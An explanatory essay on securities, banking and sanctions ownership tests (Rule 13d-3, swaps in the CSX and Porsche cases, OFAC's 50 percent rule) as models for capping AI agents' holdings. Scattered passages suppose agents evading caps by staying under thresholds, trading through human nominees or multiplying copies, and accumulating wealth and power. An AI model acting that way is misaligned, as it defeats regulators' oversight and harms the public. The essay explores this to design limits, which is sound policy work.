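# Legal tests of ownership and control as models for capping what AI agents hold and influence

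## What ownership and control tests measure, and why a cap on an AI agent needs one

Many laws depend on knowing who owns or controls a company. Securities law makes large shareholders disclose their stakes, banking law puts the companies that control banks under supervision, and other statutes limit how much of an airline or a broadcaster foreigners may own. People can disguise what they own by putting it in a friend's name or behind several layers of companies, so each field has developed tests to identify who actually has power, even when the formal record names someone else. These tests are a natural starting point for limiting what an AI agent can accumulate. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as spending money or signing contracts, with little human supervision.

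A cap is an upper limit on what one holder may own or control. The main argument for capping AI agents is that they might gather too much. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that a very capable AI could use property rights or control of companies to build up wealth and political power at everyone else's expense, though it adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might do this without legal status. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) asks whether such systems could together hold enough to influence markets or withhold resources from human use. A cap has to specify which assets belong to the agent, and this is hard because an agent generally owns nothing on paper.

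### Whose name is on the account

Legal title is ownership as formally recorded, such as by the name on a share register, deed or bank account. Open Ownership, which helps governments build registers of company owners, explains in *Predictions and facts* that only a natural person (a human being) or a legal person (an entity, such as a company, that can legally own things and be sued) can hold it. An AI system is neither kind of person under current US law.

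Some states have written the exclusion into law. Idaho's 2022 law provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and in 2024 Utah barred any governmental entity from recognising AI personhood (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). AI Frontiers also counts bans in North Dakota and Tennessee, but according to Liebman, North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person". Under a 2026 Missouri House bill and Ohio's House Bill 469, the state would not recognise an AI system as capable of owning, controlling or holding title to property, including financial accounts and digital assets.

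The word "controlling" is odd there. A legislature can decline to recognise an agent's control of an account, but the agent still has the password. If the law then treats that control as non-existent, there is nothing to count toward a cap.

Commercial products also keep the human's name on the account. OpenAI launched a payment service for agents on 13 November 2026. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent pays with the user's card without seeing the card details, and the user approves the purchase. Since 24 November the bank Wells Fargo may treat requests from a customer's AI tool as the customer's own, under terms summarised in its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). A new business account from the payments company Ant International may be an exception, since PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it as one "an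 AI agent can hold". But PYMNTS also says agents use it to move money under set permissions and the business can step in, which sounds more like the role of an authorised user than an owner.

Narrower limits on agents already exist. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, observes that agents' permissions still centre on price, timing and product. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), she imagines a user who gives an agent $5,000 to book a family holiday. That budget limits only what the agent spends on the holiday. A cap on holdings would also have to count whatever the agent handles for other users, any shares it votes and any servers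 it rents.

In some cases, there may be no name on the record. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes payment. If the record of its owners disappeared, the software would keep publishing and earning. Fagan also cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2014 that banks could let an account transact for whoever knows its passcode, with no person or company named as the holder. A search for legal title would not find whoever or whatever controlled that money.

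### Legal title and beneficial ownership

A version of this problem arose in law long before AI agents, and it affects most people who own shares. When a client buys shares through a broker, the broker usually holds them in "street name", as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *Street Name*. The company's records list the broker or a nominee, meaning someone who holds an asset in their own name on another's behalf, while the broker's books list the client as the real or "beneficial" owner. Nominees can also hide an owner, and the rest of this subject mostly uses the word in that sense. A client who prefers to appear in the company's records can choose registered ownership instead, one of the options in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on holding securities.

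If a law capped shareholdings and its enforcers checked only the company's register, they would count all the clients' shares as the broker's and none as the clients' own.

A beneficial owner is the person who has the real power over an asset or its benefits, regardless of who holds legal title. Definitions vary. According to Knobel's *Beneficial ownership definitions*, the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, includes the natural persons who ultimately own, control or benefit from a company or trust, or who have effective control over it. In US securities law, SEC Rule 13d-3 bases its definition on voting power (the power to vote a share or direct its vote) and investment power (the power to sell it or direct its sale).

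The same person usually has both power over an asset and the benefit of it. A broker's client, for example, decides when to sell and keeps the proceeds. But an AI agent may decide when to sell while the proceeds go to its user. A test based on benefit therefore always identifies the user, however little the user knows about what is going on, and only a test based on power can identify the agent. A fund manager who votes and sells other people's shares is in much the same position as the agent.

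Under most national laws, software also cannot be a beneficial owner because, as Open Ownership notes, a beneficial owner must be a natural person. Open Ownership concedes that an AI may effectively control a legitimate company, and advises registrars to verify that the people named as owners are human. That is sensible for a register whose purpose is to find someone to hold responsible. A cap, however, is meant to measure how much has accumulated under one agent, so the law would have to borrow the test of power and drop the requirement that the holder be human. The owner's title may not mean much anyway, because the line between managing someone else's property and holding one's own can disappear quickly in practice, as *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* points out.

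### The four questions

However much the statutes differ, each has to settle four questions before anyone can put a number next to a name.

A share counts as a holding, and an option to buy one or a power of attorney over someone else's votes might too. Knobel would have registers list anyone who holds a power of attorney over a company or can withdraw money from its accounts, even if they own none of it. An AI agent with a company's payment credentials would fit that description, except that it isn't a person.

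**Whose holdings are added together?** Attribution means treating what one person or company holds as held by another, as when a subsidiary's holdings count as its parent's. A group is two or more holders whom the law counts as one because they act together, so three funds with 4 percent each that agree to vote as a bloc count as a single 12 percent holder. Applying either rule to AI agents first requires deciding what counts as one agent, which is unclear. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Under a cap of $1 million per agent, the original and its copies could hold $1 million in total if they count as one agent, or $18 million if they count as eighteen. There is also no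 obvious physical object to count, because an agent is a script that calls a language model, as soniafpearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, and one script can call several models while several scripts call the same one.

**How does ownership pass through intermediate companies?** Suppose company A owns 60 percent of company B, and B owns 40 percent of company C. Multiplying the stakes gives A 24 percent of C. But A's majority in B lets it decide how B votes its whole 40 percent, so counting the votes A controls gives it 40 percent of C. A is therefore within a 25 percent limit on the first calculation and over it on the second.

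**What counts as control below a majority?** Lawyers use "controlling influence" for power over a company's management or policies that falls short of majority ownership. A shareholder's percentage alone is a poor guide to whether they have it. In Knobel's example, Paul owns 30 percent of a company and Mary owns 70 percent, so Mary wins every vote and Paul controls nothing. If the other 70 percent belonged instead to thousands of small investors who rarely vote, Paul might well run the company. Investors can also control a company without owning shares. Foreign investors, for example, have used loans, options and powers of attorney to direct Chinese companies that they are not legally allowed to own.

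### Disclosure, supervision and prohibition

The regimes also differ in what happens to a holder once the test is met.

US securities law requires anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to report the stake publicly. The purpose is to warn other investors and the company that someone may be building towards control. The holder can generally keep buying after filing the report.

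Banking law is meant to keep banks safe and separate from ordinary commerce. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises companies that control a US bank and restricts their other business. Its control rule helps determine which minority investors count as controlling a bank.

Foreign-ownership and media rules forbid holdings above a set limit. US law requires US citizens to hold at least 75 percent of the voting interest in a US airline, to keep a strategic industry under national control. Media-ownership rules limit how many stations one owner may have, or how large an audience, so that no single owner dominates what the public hears. A holder above the limit has to sell, restructure or win an exemption, and the company may lose its licence.

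All of these have a threshold, the percentage at which a legal duty or prohibition begins, but the numbers are not interchangeable, mainly because the consequences of a mistake differ so much. A disclosure threshold that catches too many people produces some unnecessary forms. Knobel defends wide disclosure on this ground, comparing it to airport security, which every passenger goes through although almost none are terrorists. He reports that, according to 2020 findings, Argentina, Botswana, Ecuador and Saudi Arabia required registration of anyone with even one share. A cap could not sensibly be set that low. A 25 percent disclosure threshold puts Paul's harmless stake on a register, whereas a 25 percent cap would force him to sell part of it.

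A cap gives people more reason to cheat than a disclosure rule does, because hiding a stake lets them keep what the cap would forbid them to own. An agent could do this easily. soniafpearson suggests that it could pay a person to open an account on its behalf and use that person as a legal and financial shield. A cap also depends on reporting, since a regulator cannot enforce a limit on a total that nobody has compiled, and that is a reason to start with disclosure for agents.

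### Fixed percentages and judgments on the facts

A bright-line test decides ownership or control by a fixed number or a listed fact. The common anti-money-laundering test, for example, counts anyone with more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes as a beneficial owner. The test is quick, predictable, and simple enough for a junior bank clerk to apply, but people can easily avoid it by keeping their holdings at or below 25 percent. If four siblings each hold exactly 25 percent, they own the whole company between them, but none of them counts as a beneficial owner under this test.

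The alternative is for an official or a court to judge from the facts who actually has power. British and EU definitions add open-ended phrases such as "influence" or "effective control" to their percentages because these are harder to evade, with no number to stay below. Judging the facts takes longer, its outcome is less certain, and much depends on who investigates. Knobel expects an experienced officer to notice when something is odd about a company and investigate further, but expects an inexperienced or unwilling one not to.

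Even a careful inquiry into control can produce a strange result. In the Esteem case, which Knobel recounts, a Jersey court considered a trust whose trustees had made many transactions at the request of Sheikh Fahad and had never refused him. The court found that he did not control the trust, because the trustees might have considered each request in good faith and found it reasonable. If a company director approved everything an AI agent proposed, the director could argue on the same reasoning that the agent controls nothing.

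A fixed number also has a technical advantage for agents, because software can check it automatically, which it can't do with the Jersey court's inquiry. Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry for companies that AI systems would run. It would record the limits of each agent's authority, for example $10,000 per commitment. The other party's software would check the registry before dealing, which they estimate would take roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and any transaction outside the agent's authority would fail. But an agent can also calculate how far it is from a published percentage before every trade, stop just short of it, and place the next order in another name.

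## What counts as a holding, and who counts as one holder: securities disclosure

Since the Williams Act of 1968, US securities law has dealt with investors who stay just under published percentages or buy through other people. At the time, buyers had started taking over companies by offering to buy shares directly from the public, and shareholders often had to decide whether to sell without knowing who was buying or why. Congress responded with section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, the source of the 5 percent reporting duty. The section did not define "beneficial owner", and the SEC later supplied a test in Rule 13d-3.

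### The text of Rule 13d-3

Under the current text of *Determination of beneficial owner* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a person with either voting power or investment power is a beneficial owner. The power may come "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship, or otherwise", so unwritten agreements count. Dividends and gains are not part of the test.

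The rule also covers anyone who shares one of these powers. If a fund manager can sell a client's 6 percent stake while the client keeps the votes, each of them beneficially owns 6 percent. Reported holdings can therefore add up to more than 100 percent of a company. That does little harm in a disclosure system, but a cap would need a rule for whose limit a shared holding counts against.

A right to obtain shares counts as holding them if the holder can use it within 60 days. Such rights include an option, a right to convert a bond into shares, and a right to revoke a trust and take back the shares it holds. If the holder acquired the right in order to influence control of the company, it counts immediately, even if the holder cannot use it for years.

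Suppose a company has 1 million shares, and an investor owns 40,000 of them and holds warrants (rights to buy newly issued shares) for another 20,000. The rule adds the 20,000 to both the investor's holding and the company's total. The investor is therefore treated as holding 60,000 of 1,020,000 shares, or 5.9 percent, and has to report. Everyone else's percentage is still based on 1 million shares.

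Several kinds of business are exempt from the definition even though they have some power over shares. A broker does not become a beneficial owner merely because its name is on the register and stock-exchange rules let it vote clients' shares on routine matters. A bank that takes shares as security for a loan is not an owner until the borrower defaults and the bank decides to vote or sell them. The bank loses this exemption if the loan was a way of influencing control of the company. An underwriter that buys new shares from a company to resell them does not count as their owner for the first 40 days.

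Rule 13d-3(b) is meant to cover arrangements that nobody thought to list. Anyone who uses a trust, proxy, power of attorney or other "contract, arrangement, or device" to avoid becoming a beneficial owner, as part of a plan to evade reporting, counts as the beneficial owner anyway. The difficulty is that the test depends on why someone made the arrangement. If two investors sign identical contracts and only one does so to escape reporting, only that investor is a beneficial owner under this clause.

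### The long form, the short form and the deadlines

An investor who passes 5 percent normally files Schedule 13D. It states who the investor is, how many shares they have, where the money came from and what they intend to do.

Schedule 13G is a shorter form for investors who are not trying to influence control. Banks, insurers, pension funds and other regulated institutions can use it for shares they hold in the ordinary course of business. Other passive investors can use it if they hold less than 20 percent. People who pass 5 percent without making the kind of purchase that section 13(d) covers also file it. For example, according to SEC staff guidance, someone who already owns more than 5 percent when a company first registers its shares, and buys no more, files a 13G.

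The deadlines changed when the SEC adopted *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), a set of amendments and guidance, in October 2023:

| Filing | Old deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First 13D | 10 days after passing 5 percent | 5 business days after passing 5 percent |
| Update to a 13D | "Promptly" after a material change | 2 business days after a material change |
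| First 13G, passive investor | 10 days after passing 5 percent | 5 business days after passing 5 percent |
| First 13G, institution or exempt investor | 45 days after the end of the year | 45 days after the end of the quarter |
| 13G, institution passing 10 percent | 10 days after the end of the month | 5 business days after the end of the month |
| General update to a 13G | 45 days after the end of the year, for any change | 45 days after the end of the quarter, for a material change |

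The amendments took effect in February 2024, but the new 13G deadlines started in September 2024 (Alston & Bird, 2023).

The ten-day deadline for the first 13D dated from 1968. The SEC argued that technology had made the delay unnecessary, and that it let some people trade on market-moving information that others did not have. The SEC had proposed five calendar days for the first 13D and one business day for updates. Funds and lawyers objected that one day was unworkable and would lead to mistakes. Several said that people already understood "promptly" to mean about two business days, so the two-business-day deadline the SEC adopted for updates may not have changed much in practice.

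An institution that passes 5 percent on 2 January, and stays below 10 percent, still need not file until 15 May. A regulator using filings like these to enforce a cap would have figures up to four and a half months old.

Rule 13d-3 had not changed again by July 2026, but in February 2025 the SEC's staff took a stricter view of who may use the short form. A large investor that tells a company it will vote against directors unless the company adopts a particular policy may now have to file a 13D instead.

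### How a swap gives an investor the gains without the shares

The test leaves out gains and losses, so an investor can take on shares' gains and losses without becoming a beneficial owner. Investors usually do this through a cash-settled total return swap, a contract in which a bank pays the investor what a set number of shares earns, and the investor pays the bank interest and covers any losses.

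Suppose a company has 12.5 million shares trading at $50. A fund signs one-year swaps with two banks, each covering 500,000 shares, together covering 8 percent of the company. The shares are worth $50 million, and the fund agrees to pay 5 percent interest on that amount, or $2.5 million. If the price rises to $60 and the company pays a dividend of $1 a share, the banks owe the fund $10 million for the rise and $1 million for the dividends. After interest, the fund makes $8.5 million. If the price falls to $45, the fund owes $5 million for the fall and $2.5 million in interest, less the $1 million in dividends, so it loses $6.5 million. In both cases, the fund gains or loses the same amount as if it had borrowed $50 million at 5 percent and bought the shares.

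Each bank will usually buy 500,000 shares as a hedge, so that it earns on the shares whatever it owes the fund on the swap. Its profit comes from interest and fees rather than from betting against the company. Each bank then holds 4 percent, below the threshold, and the fund holds no shares. If they have no other positions in the company, none of them has to file a 13D or 13G.

The banks can also vote the shares they hold as hedges. In his 2008 judgment in *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*, the leading US case on swaps, trial judge Lewis Kaplan found that banks' voting practices varied. Some did not vote their hedge shares, some said they decided for themselves, and some might vote as a client wished. Kaplan also pointed out that a bank hoping for more swap business knows how an activist client would like it to vote.

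Even a bank that never votes can help its client. In the example, the two banks' abstention would leave 8 percent of the shares unvoted. If the fund also owned 10 percent outright, it would have 10.9 percent of the remaining votes.

Swaps are also easy to turn into shares. The parties can agree to settle in shares instead of cash, or the fund can end the swaps and buy shares while the banks are selling their hedges. Kaplan noted that before this happens, other investors do not bid up the price, and the company may not learn how large the position is until the fund chooses to disclose it.

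### CSX and the swaps of The Children's Investment Fund

CSX operates one of the largest railroads in the United States. In 2006 a hedge fund manager, The Children's Investment Fund Management (TCI), concluded that CSX would be worth more with different policies and, if necessary, different managers. Kaplan traced its position from the first swaps on 20 October 2006. TCI had exposure to 1.7 percent of CSX's shares by the end of that month, 8.8 percent by the end of the year and 13.6 percent by 15 February 2007, though it owned no shares at that point. It had spread the swaps among eight banks to keep each bank's hedge from passing 5 percent, because a bank that passed 5 percent would have had to disclose its swaps with TCI.

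TCI described the swaps as more than a bet on the price. Snehal Amin, one of its partners, told CSX that TCI could convert them into shares at any time, and in February 2007 he said that TCI "owned" 14 percent. Amin denied both statements at trial, and Kaplan did not believe him.

In April 2007 TCI began replacing some of the swaps with shares, because it expected a fight over board seats and wanted votes it could rely on. By October it owned about 4 percent of CSX directly. It then started moving swaps covering about 9 percent of the company from six other banks to Deutsche Bank and Citigroup. TCI said it was worried about the other banks' credit, but its head, Christopher Hohn, admitted that he and Amin had discussed whether the two banks might help in a vote. A hedge fund inside Deutsche Bank had its own position in CSX.

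CSX sued in March 2008, arguing that TCI should have reported long before. The SEC's staff wrote to the court in TCI's favour. According to a note by the law firm Willkie (2008), the staff made an exception for a transaction that "is a sham or creates a false appearance".

Kaplan disagreed with the staff. He relied on the evasion clause, finding that TCI had used the swaps to prevent beneficial ownership from arising, as part of a plan to avoid reporting. TCI therefore counted as the beneficial owner of the banks' hedge shares. Kaplan also saw persuasive arguments that TCI had beneficial ownership under the ordinary definition, but he did not decide that question.

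On appeal, the three judges in the Second Circuit's *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011) disagreed about when a swap makes someone a beneficial owner and left the question open. One of them, Ralph Winter, wrote separately that a cash-settled swap does not do so by itself. In his view, the bank and the investor would also need an agreement or understanding, for instance about how the bank votes its hedge shares or whether it sells them to the investor when the swap ends.

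Winter thought the swaps were a poor way to take control of a company. When TCI wanted votes, it had to end swaps and buy shares at the market price, so it paid for both the swaps and the shares. He also wanted investors to know in advance what they have to report, without years of litigation about their state of mind.

His point about cost is good, and TCI's own switch to shares supports it. But requiring an agreement leaves a large gap, because a bank that wants to keep a client does not need to be told how to vote. If nobody says anything, there is no understanding for a court to find. TCI also took trouble over which banks held the hedge shares, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the swaps gave it no influence.

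### Porsche's options and the European rule

On 26 October 2008 Porsche disclosed a much larger position, made up of 42.6 percent of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5 percent, for a total of 74.1 percent. German law did not then count cash-settled options towards its disclosure thresholds, so Porsche had been able to build up the options without reporting them.

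The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20 percent of Volkswagen, which left less than 6 percent for everyone else. Many investors had sold the stock short, meaning they had borrowed shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, and they now had to compete for the few that remained. The price rose from a little over €200 before the announcement to pass €1,000 two days after it, and Volkswagen was briefly the most valuable company in the world.

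TCI and Porsche used much the same method, but they left different people uninformed. TCI told CSX's managers about its position early on to put pressure on them, while other shareholders lacked the details. Porsche's counterparties knew about their own contracts, but traders generally did not know how few Volkswagen shares were left to buy.

The European Union closed this gap with Directive 2013/50/EU, which member states had to put into national law by November 2015. Investors must add to the shares they own any instruments with a similar economic effect, including those that pay only cash. The directive adjusts cash-settled instruments by their "delta", how far the instrument's value moves when the share price moves by one euro. An option with a delta of 0.5 on 10 percent of a company's shares counts as 5 percent. An ordinary total return swap has a delta of about 1, so the whole amount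 counts.

TCI's exposure to CSX was about 2.7 percent in mid-November 2006. Under a rule like this, TCI would have passed 5 percent by the end of that year, and nobody would have had to prove why it chose swaps or what it had told its banks. It actually filed a 13D in December 2007.

The European rule counts some people who have no votes and never intend to get any. It can also count the same shares twice, once for the bank that bought them and once for the client with the swap. This overcounting is tolerable in a disclosure register, but a cap that counted holdings the same way would force harmless investors to sell. A limit on AI agents could use the European method to decide what an agent must report and a narrower test to decide what it must sell.

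### When several investors count as one

The group rule in Section 13(d)(3) covers investors who divide a stake among themselves. It applies when they act together "for the purpose of acquiring, holding, or disposing of securities", and SEC rules extend it to groups formed for voting. The members do not need a written contract. According to the Second Circuit, a court looks for a common objective and for direct or circumstantial evidence of a formal or informal understanding.

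The other investor in the CSX case was the hedge fund 3G. On 7 February 2007, one of its employees emailed a colleague that CSX's deadline for nominating directors that year had passed. 3G had no investment in CSX at the time, so Kaplan took the email as a sign that 3G was interested in a board fight from the start. 3G began buying two days later and had 1.9 percent of the company within about a week. Kaplan found that 3G and TCI had formed a group by 13 February at the latest, ten months before they disclosed one.

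The funds relied partly, in their defence, on having started conversations by saying they were not forming a group. Kaplan was unimpressed, and wrote that the law "is concerned with substance, not incantations and formalities".

The Second Circuit wanted a more specific finding than Kaplan's, which was that the funds had acted in concert "with respect to CSX securities". Funds can coordinate about a company in many ways, such as by sharing research or pressing managers for the same reforms. The judges sent the case back for him to decide whether the funds had combined specifically to acquire, hold, vote or dispose of shares that they owned outright. Their combined shares, excluding all swaps, had passed 5 percent by 10 April 2007, so if they were already such a group by then, they had to report by 20 April, eight months before they did.

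Parallel conduct is difficult to interpret because investors can act alike without an agreement. Two funds may read the same accounts, both decide that a railroad is undervalued, and buy in the same week. Each may also expect the other to support it in a vote. Their trading records could look just like those of two funds that had agreed to act together.

Deciding whether investors count as one holder gets harder when one encourages others to buy. In early 2007 Hohn told a partner at the fund Lone Pine to "take a look" at CSX, and told the head of another fund, Deccan Value Advisors, to buy it. Kaplan found that TCI was trying to get shares to friendly investors. But a fund that buys on a tip may have promised nothing in return, and CSX brought its case only against TCI and 3G. Copies of one AI agent could make identical purchases without exchanging any messages.

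Marco Becht, Julian Franks and colleagues studied 1,740 activist campaigns in 23 countries for *Returns to Hedge Fund Activism* (2017) and found that almost a quarter involved more than one activist pursuing the same company. Those campaigns earned much higher returns than campaigns by a single activist. This gives funds a good reason to join in even if no one has asked them to, so the quarter is best read as an upper estimate of the share of campaigns that involved an agreement among activists.

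### What the SEC adopted and declined in 2023

The SEC had tried to deal with both problems in a February 2022 proposal. The proposed Rule 13d-3(e) would have made some holders of cash-settled derivatives beneficial owners of the underlying shares if they held the derivatives to influence control. The rule would not have covered "security-based swaps", the legal category that includes a swap on one company's stock, so contracts like TCI's would have stayed under the existing rule.

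In support of the proposal, the SEC argued that the holder of a derivative might influence how its bank votes or whether the bank sells its shares, and might be well placed to buy them later. The SEC added that the bank's purchases reduce the number of shares that could vote against the holder's plans. Supporters said that investors deserved to know about large hidden positions, and that shareholders could judge an activist's proposals better if they knew what the activist stood to gain. Some cited a fund that had reportedly used forward contracts (agreements to buy at a later date) to conceal an interest that it then converted into a profitable stake.

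Opponents replied that the SEC had no evidence of a real problem. Several said that banks do not consult clients about how to vote the shares the banks hold as hedges, and that standard contracts rule out such consultation. Others worried that the rule would require daily calculations, discourage activism, and unintentionally affect the many other laws and contracts that use the term "beneficial ownership".

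The last of these is a strong objection, since changing a shared definition could alter duties unrelated to takeovers. The claim about banks is weaker. It may well be true of most banks, but the evidence in the CSX case was that practices varied, and TCI had chosen its banks with votes in mind.

The SEC dropped the proposal and published guidance on the existing rule. Under that guidance, a cash-settled derivative can make its holder a beneficial owner if it gives them voting or investment power, if it is part of a plan to evade reporting, or if it comes with a right to acquire the shares. A side understanding can create that right even when the contract provides only for cash. The guidance repeats what the SEC said about swaps in 2011 and leaves open whether a court should follow Kaplan or Winter when an investor chooses swaps to avoid reporting but has no understanding with its bank.

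One amendment now requires anyone who files a 13D to disclose every derivative they hold on the company's shares, including those that pay only cash. But an investor who holds only swaps may not have to file a 13D. In TCI's view of the law, it was in this position until it started buying shares.

The SEC had proposed removing the word "agreed" from its rule on groups, so that nobody could argue that a group required an express agreement. It had also proposed that if an investor privately told others about an upcoming 13D filing to get them to buy, and they bought as a result, they would all count as a group. It adopted neither change. The SEC instead issued guidance that people who act together for one of the purposes in the statute may be a group without an express agreement, and that a tip of this kind can be evidence of a group, which leaves the question for a court to decide.

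The SEC also declined to adopt an exemption for shareholders who consult one another without trying to influence control, and again relied on guidance instead. It did adopt rules under which shares that a member buys after the group forms count towards the group's total, but transfers between members don't count as new purchases.

### What investors pay for reporting late

Kaplan issued his judgment on 11 June 2008, two weeks before CSX's shareholders were due to vote. CSX had asked him to stop the funds from voting the 6.4 percent of its shares that they had acquired after forming their group, but he concluded that precedent did not allow it. The Second Circuit agreed, because section 13(d) exists to inform shareholders, and shareholders had about six months after the funds' filing in December 2007 to consider the information before voting.

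The funds won seats on the board (McDermott, *Second Circuit Issues Opinion in CSX v. TCI*, 2011). Kaplan had at least ordered them not to violate section 13(d) again, but in July 2011, three years after the election, the appeals court cancelled that order and sent the case back.

On this reasoning, a fund can hide its stake for most of a year and keep all its votes if it files well before the meeting. The court observed that cancelling the votes might have hurt other shareholders who knew all the facts and still sided with the funds. That concern is reasonable under a disclosure law, but a cap would need a rule that cancels votes above the limit, because those are the votes it is supposed to prevent.

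An informed vote also doesn't help people who sold their shares before the disclosure. The SEC's case over Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter stock in 2022 centred on these sellers. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that in January 2022 Musk's wealth manager told a broker to start buying Twitter shares through Musk's revocable trust, but not to exceed 5 percent. It alleges that in March, on Musk's instructions, the manager told the broker to continue past that level.

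The trust passed 5 percent on 14 March, so under the deadline at the time a report was due by 24 March. Musk filed on 4 April, when the stake was more than 9 percent, and Twitter's share price rose 27 percent that day, from $39.31 to $49.97. Between the deadline and the filing, the trust had bought more than $500 million of stock from people who did not know about his stake. Today's deadline would have fallen on 21 March, but shortening the deadline does little about holders who file late.

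He also used the short form, filing a 13G on 4 April. That form is for investors who are not trying to influence control, but he had accepted a board seat the day before, and the SEC alleges that he had already told Twitter's directors he was considering buying the company. He filed a 13D on 5 April.

The SEC sued Musk in January 2025 and sought $150 million, the amount it said he had saved by filing late. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026) reported that, according to Musk's attorney, the agency had asked a month earlier for more than $200 million to settle. On 4 May 2026 the SEC added Musk's revocable trust as a defendant, withdrew the demand for $150 million and asked the court to approve a settlement. Under the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026), the trust pays a $1.5 million penalty without admitting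 the allegations, and the SEC drops its claim against Musk personally.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement on 8 July 2026, despite what she called "red flags". *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the SEC argued this was its largest penalty ever for this type of violation, and that it had not usually recovered profits in such cases. The agency's lawyers also cited the cost and risk of appeals, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’* (2026). Sooknanan replied that comparisons with other cases were difficult when the alleged violation had saved $150 million. The penalty is 1 percent of that amount and goes to the government, so the people who sold to the trust get none of it.

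The trust's role is also odd because Musk is its only trustee and beneficiary, and he can revoke it. Rule 13d-3 counts the shares as his whether he controls them as trustee or could take them back by revoking the trust. The SEC told the court that it had never before settled a section 13(d) case with a trust without including the trustee or beneficiary.

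## Tracing ownership through chains of companies

Musk held his Twitter shares through a single trust that he ran himself, so tracing them to him was easy. Tracing is harder when several companies stand between a person and an asset and each has other shareholders.

Proportional counting multiplies the stakes along the chain to measure an investor's economic share. If an investor owns 60 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B, the investor's share of B is 30 percent. If B paid a $100 dividend and A passed on its share, the investor would get $30.

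All-or-nothing counting comes closer to measuring votes. The investor controls A, so A's whole 50 percent of B counts as the investor's. An investor with only 40 percent of A would usually count as holding none of B.

The choice between proportional and all-or-nothing counting can reverse which owners must be reported. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, requires healthcare providers to disclose anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, and it counts indirect stakes proportionally. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of ownership or control percentages* gives two examples. Someone with 10 percent of a company that owns 80 percent of a provider has an 8 percent stake, which the provider must report. Someone with 80 percent of a company that owns 5 percent of a provider has a 4 percent stake, which the provider does not have to report. All-or-nothing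 counting would give the first person nothing and the second person 5 percent, so the provider would report only the second.

### The 50 percent rule in US sanctions

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most US sanctions. Americans generally may not deal with anyone on its main list, and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to someone on it. Under the 50 percent rule, the same restrictions apply to any company in which people on the list own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on the list.

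OFAC counts indirect stakes on an all-or-nothing basis. In one example from its published FAQs, a sanctioned person, X, owns 50 percent of company A, which owns 50 percent of company B. The rule covers A because X owns half of it, and covers B because A owns half of B. Multiplying the stakes would give X only 25 percent of B.

In another example, X owns 25 percent of both A and B, and A and B each own half of company C. X's proportional share of C, and of its profits, is again 25 percent, but this time the rule doesn't cover C, because X's stakes in A and B are both too small to count.

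A long chain greatly widens the gap between the two methods. If X owns half of one company, which owns half of the next, and so on through ten companies, X's proportional share of the last is less than 0.1 percent, but the sanctions still cover that company.

Since August 2014 OFAC has also added together the stakes of different sanctioned people, so a company falls under the rule if two of them own 25 percent each, even if they have no connection to each other. This is much simpler than the group rule in securities law, which requires a court to find that investors acted together. A cap on AI agents could add up the holdings of every copy of an agent in the same way, without anyone having to prove that the copies acted together.

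The rule depends only on ownership. A sanctioned person who runs a company and owns 45 percent of it does not bring it under the rule, although OFAC advises caution in dealing with such companies and can add them to the sanctions list by name.

### How Oleg Deripaska's stake fell below 50 percent

In April 2018 OFAC sanctioned the Russian industrialist Oleg Deripaska and several of his companies, including the holding company En+ and the aluminium producer Rusal, in which En+ had a large stake. Deripaska owned about 70 percent of En+. Under a deal with OFAC he reduced this to 44.95 percent, and OFAC lifted the sanctions on En+ and Rusal in January 2019.

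After the deal, En+ owned about 57 percent of Rusal, so Deripaska's proportional share of Rusal was still about 26 percent. Under the 50 percent rule, however, his indirect stake counted as zero.

Besides cutting Deripaska's stake in En+ from 70 to 45 percent, the deal with OFAC limited him to 35 percent of the votes, gave independent trustees the votes on other shares, and required a mostly independent board. These conditions mattered because some of the other shareholders were close to him. The New York Times reported in January 2019 that Deripaska and his allies would still own a majority of En+. OFAC approved the restructuring openly, so it was not evasion, but it shows that a drop in one owner's stake may be a poor guide to who has power. An owner who restructured without OFAC's involvement could reach the same percentage with none of the other conditions.

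### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

US export controls had no equivalent of the 50 percent rule until September 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other organisations that US exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. Before then, listing a company did not automatically restrict subsidiaries that were separate legal entities, so the company could try to get the same goods through them.

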